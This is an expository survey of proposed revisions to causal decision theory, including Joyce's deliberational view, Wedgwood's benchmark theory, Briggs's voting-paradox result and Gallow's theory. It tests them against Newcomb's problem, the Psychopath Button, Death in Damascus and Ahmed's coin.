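Joyce and Frank Arntzenius keep CDT's formula but change the credences that go into it. Levinstein and Soares explain Joyce's version with an agent in Death in Damascus who starts out 90% sure that she will stay.

1. She calculates that staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899.
2. She thinks of herself as someone who does what has the higher value, so this result is evidence that she will flee. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will.
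3. Death is then more likely to be in Aleppo, so she calculates again with her new credences.
4. She stops when a new calculation gives her no reason to change her credences. This happens when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay, and the two options have the same value.

Joyce's reason for this is that each calculation gives the agent free information, which a rational agent should use before she acts. This is a good reason, and it doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about psychopaths. It also explains away the strangest advice above. An agent who presses the button because she is sure that she won't has stopped deliberating too early. If she continues, she reaches a credence of 0.1 that she will press, where both options are worth 0.

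But it is not clear what she should do then. Joyce holds that she may choose either option. Arntzenius holds that CDT only determines what she should believe about her choice. Neither can say, as Egan wanted, that pressing would be irrational. Levinstein and Soares, who reject CDT, still think Joyce's answer is close to right here, since the agent will probably not press. Podgorski points out that Joyce can call the credence of 0.1 a decision if he adopts David Velleman's view that deciding is forming a certain kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. That would mean accepting a substantial claim about the mind to accommodate a few cases.

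Deliberation doesn't always remove the influence of the agent's first guess either. In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz describes an agent who is rewarded for pressing the same button as her twin, red or green. Deliberation can settle on either colour, but it settles on red from a much wider range of starting credences. So two agents who differ only in what they first expect to do can end up pressing different buttons.

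Ahmed's case of the random coin is a bigger problem for Joyce's approach. Suppose the agent in Damascus can travel to Aleppo for free, or can pay $1 to have her destination determined by a coin toss that Death cannot predict. Without the coin she will certainly die, and with it she survives half the time, so on EDT the coin is worth $499 and either city is worth $0. On CDT the coin is also worth $499. But her credences about Death's location add up to 1, so going to the city where she thinks he is less likely to be is worth at least $500. On CDT, then, she should not buy the coin, however long she deliberates. A causal decision theorist will point out that the coin costs her a dollar and doesn't change where Death is, but it is hard to believe that she should refuse it.

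### Comparing options within a state

Wedgwood's *benchmark theory* replaces CDT's formula. Starting from Gandalf's remark in Tolkien that we can choose only what to do with the time we have, Wedgwood concludes that an agent should ignore whether she is in a good or a bad state of the world, since she cannot affect that, and compare her options only within each state. CDT already does this, because adding the same amount to every option's value in one state doesn't change how CDT ranks them.

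He combines this with EDT's conditional probabilities. The benchmark for a state is the average value of the options in that state, and an option's comparative value there is its value minus the benchmark. The agent should choose the option with the highest expected comparative value, weighting each state by its probability given that she chooses that option:

value of A = the sum, over every state S, of P(S given A) × (U(A and S) − benchmark of S)

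In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is always $500 above the benchmark, which is the average of the two options' payoffs, and one-boxing is always $500 below it, so the agent should take both boxes. In the Psychopath Button, the benchmark is −45 if she is a psychopath and +5 if she isn't. If she presses, she is a psychopath and scores −90 − (−45) = −45. If she refrains, she isn't, and she scores 0 − 5 = −5. So she should not press, however confident she is that she will.

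The theory therefore agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem and with Egan about the button, and one idea explains both verdicts. It also agrees with CDT whenever the states are independent of the choice. With two options, it compares how far the agent would fall short by choosing each, which is 90 for pressing and 10 for refraining.

Not everyone accepts this comparison. Wedgwood imagines a predictor who put $100 in Left and $120 in Right if she expected the agent to take Left, and $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right if she expected Right. If the prediction is right, an agent who takes Left gets $20 less than she could have, and one who takes Right gets $500 less. So on benchmark theory she should take Left, and leave with $100 instead of $500. Wedgwood finds this acceptable but reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not. Schwarz changes the button case so that pressing is worth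 100 instead of 10 if the agent is not a psychopath. Refraining now falls short by 100 and pressing by 90, so on benchmark theory she should press. But if the reason not to press was that pressing would almost certainly kill her, that reason is as strong as before.

### What a third option does to the ranking

The benchmark is an average over all the options, so adding an option can change how the others rank. Schwarz adds an option X to the Psychopath Button. X is worse than the other two options in both states, and choosing it would give no evidence about whether the agent is a psychopath. The benchmark falls to −100 if she is a psychopath and to 0 if she isn't.

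| | Value if psychopath | Value if not | Comparative value if psychopath | Comparative value if not | Expected comparative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 | −110 | −10 | between −110 and −10 |

Someone who presses expects to be a psychopath and scores 10, while someone who refrains expects not to be and scores 0. She should now press, although the only change is that she has an additional, terrible option. With the other numbers fixed, pressing scores higher than refraining whenever X is worth less than −180 to a psychopath.

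Wedgwood knew of this problem, since people can nearly always do something dreadful, such as giving all their money to a politician they despise. He proposes leaving out options the agent is certain she won't choose, and dominated options. Schwarz replies that we can suppose she is not certain she won't choose X. He also asks what justifies excluding dominated options, since the benchmark formula sometimes ranks one highest. In his example, an agent can press a red button, a green one or neither, and expects her twin to do the same.

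| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The formula scores green at −30, red at −35 and neither at −40. It therefore ranks green first, although pressing neither guarantees $60 and green always pays less. Adding a rule against dominated options removes the bad verdict, but the rule does not follow from the formula. It is also easy to evade. Schwarz credits Rachael Briggs with the point that we can add a state of negligible probability in which X is the best option. X is then no longer dominated, but it still reverses the ranking.

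The terrible option isn't needed to get this result. Suppose the agent can press the button with any of her ten fingers and counts these as ten options, all equally good and equally strong evidence that she is a psychopath. The benchmark is then about −81.8 if she is a psychopath and 9.1 if she isn't. Pressing with any finger scores about −8.2 and not pressing about −9.1, so she should press. No option here dominates another, and none is more insane than pressing with one finger was.

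Wedgwood also suggests a more complicated rule. An agent considers every benchmark formed by averaging the values of some of the options, and rejects an option only if it comes out best on none of them. Read literally, this rule permits pressing in Egan's original case. If the benchmark is the value of pressing alone, pressing scores 0 and not pressing scores −10. Anyone who adopts this rule can no longer criticise CDT for permitting pressing.

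Wedgwood's other reply is that the ranking of two options may change when a third is added, because the choice is then a different situation. This seems reasonable in general, since a guest might take a biscuit when two are left on the plate but not when only one is. Schwarz agrees, and objects only that options like X clearly shouldn't affect the ranking. Wedgwood excludes such options for the same reason, but he then needs a principled way to decide which options may affect a ranking.

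### Future selves as voters

*Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) offers a general explanation of why such problems keep arising. For each option, there is a possible future self of the agent who has chosen it, updated her credences on that choice, and ranked all the options by how good she now thinks they are. A rule for choosing is then like a rule for counting these selves' votes. In the Psychopath Button, each self votes for the option she didn't choose. In most choices the selves agree, so every plausible rule gives the same result.

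Briggs proves that no rule can do everything we want when the selves disagree. A reader in a forum discussion of the paper explains that the proof gives two conditions any adequate theory must meet and shows that no theory meets both. The conditions concern only the order in which the selves rank the options, and the reader argues that the conflict therefore remains even if we also know how strongly each self prefers one option to another.

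An invented example shows how a conflict of this sort can arise. A nearly perfect predictor has filled three boxes according to which one she expected the agent to take:

| | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| Box 2 | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| Box 3 | $20 | $0 | $10 |

It seems sensible to require an agent to rank box 1 above box 2 if she would think box 1 better whichever of the two she had taken. If she takes box 1, she expects it to hold $10 and box 2 nothing. If she takes box 2, she expects $20 in box 1 and $10 in box 2. So she should rank box 1 above box 2 and, by the same reasoning, box 2 above box 3 and box 3 above box 1. No ranking can meet all three requirements. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority votes can produce cycles like this.

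Wedgwood treats Briggs's result as a relative of Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. He rejects the analogue of one of Arrow's conditions, the Pareto principle, under which an option that every self prefers to another must rank above it. He thinks the ranking should depend on how strongly each option's self favors that option. The drawback is clear in the example of the red and green buttons, where all three selves prefer pressing neither to pressing green, but the benchmark formula still ranks green first.

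Critics say that followers of EDT and CDT can make plans that they will predictably want to abandon. Gerard Rothfus argues in *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice* that, on the assumptions that support this charge, it also applies to every theory that satisfies two attractive conditions.

### Newer rules

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, argues that a choice can bring an agent two kinds of news. It can show how much the world has provided for her, such as how much money is in a box, and how much better or worse she has made things by choosing as she did. He thinks she should ignore the first kind and use the second, so she should still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

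In his version of Death in Damascus, Death correctly predicts 90% of people who go to Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo, her expected value is 4, and she should think Damascus would have given her 6, so she is 2 worse off than if she had gone there. If she goes to Damascus, her expected value is 1, and Aleppo would have given her 9, so she is 8 worse off. So Aleppo is better. On CDT, by contrast, she should go to Aleppo only if she is less than 80% sure that she will.

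With two options, this is the same comparison as in benchmark theory, so it also leads to pressing when Schwarz raises the reward to 100. With more options, Gallow's theory has two advantages. Adding options that are just like existing ones never changes its verdicts, so it doesn't matter how many fingers the agent could press with. And an option that is preferable to each of the others in a two-way choice is also preferable when all of them are available. Orthodox CDT lacks this second property, because it permits an agent to buy Ahmed's coin if her only alternative is one city and she is confident enough that Death is there, but not if she can choose between both cities and the coin.

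In exchange, Gallow's theory sometimes ranks an unratifiable option above a ratifiable one, and in rare cases it recommends a dominated option. He counts this in its favour because some such choices seem rational to him. Levinstein and Soares offer a case where the dominated option looks attractive. An agent can travel to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or she can climb Mount Olympus. Wherever Death is waiting, she would do better in either city than on the mountain. But she knows that Death will find her, and dying on Olympus is worth $500 to her because she would get to talk to the gods, while dying in a city is worth nothing. They think she should climb, but every standard version of CDT forbids it. Causal decision theorists often defend two-boxing by saying that nobody should choose a dominated option, so anyone who agrees with Gallow about the rare cases needs another defence.

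Podgorski's theory treats a decision as a tournament in which each option is compared with every other, and the overall results determine the winner. This is a natural way to extend a rule for two options, but in the example with three boxes each box wins one comparison and loses one. Breaking such circles when the margins differ requires a scoring rule, which then needs a justification. Podgorski also argues that many ethical theories evaluate an act using something that depends on whether the agent performs it, so they face the same difficulties as CDT. David Barnett's proposal is closer to Jeffrey's. He treats ratifiability as a matter of degree, so one unratifiable option can be better than another.

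### Progress or patchwork

| | Newcomb's problem | Psychopath Button | Ahmed's coin | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with the agent's initial credences | two boxes | depends on what she expects to do | do not buy | advice that is independent of her expectations about her choice |
| CDT, ratifiable options only | two boxes | no rational option | no rational option | there is always a rational option |
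| CDT after deliberation | two boxes | either | do not buy | a definite verdict about the act |
| Benchmark theory | two boxes | do not press | buy | the ranking of two options is independent of a third |
| Gallow's theory | two boxes | do not press | buy | the agent never chooses a dominated option |

The revisions do more than make exceptions for particular cases. The comparison that Wedgwood and Gallow use for two options doesn't refer to psychopaths or Death, and someone could accept the reason for it before hearing of Egan's cases. Its advice also doesn't depend on q. The comparison would be a clear improvement on CDT if decision theorists agreed about every choice between two options.

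They do not agree, though. The evidence for the revisions is also weaker than the number of cases suggests. Most of Egan's examples have the same structure as the variant in which the agent's family lives in Aleppo, so a single mistaken intuition could account for all of those. Schwarz doesn't share that intuition and thinks CDT is right about the Psychopath Button. His variant with a reward of 100 also suggests that the new theories reach the same verdict as people but for a different reason, which is a common sign of overfitting.

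With three or more options, benchmark theory starts to look like patchwork. Wedgwood's formula gives bad verdicts about insane options, so he excludes them. But his definition of "insane" fails to exclude some of them, and his more complicated rule permits the choice that the theory was meant to forbid. He denies that the exclusions are ad hoc. He sees no point in considering an option the agent knows she will never choose, and he argues that a dominated option loses to the one that dominates it wherever the benchmark lies. The second argument is a reason to ignore dominated options, but it compares options two at a time, whereas the formula that needs the repair compares all of them together. He says the approach needs much more work, above all to find out whether it could have an analogue of a representation theorem.

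Gallow's theory is better in this respect, because he specifies in advance which general properties he wants to keep and which he will give up. But if Briggs is right, no theory can have all of them, and reactions to Egan's cases don't show which ones matter most. Joyce's version of CDT adds only the requirement to use free information. Someone who cares most about dominance has a good reason to keep CDT in that form and accept that pressing the button is sometimes permissible. Joyce's version is harder to accept in Ahmed's coin case, where its agent refuses to pay $1 for an even chance of surviving.
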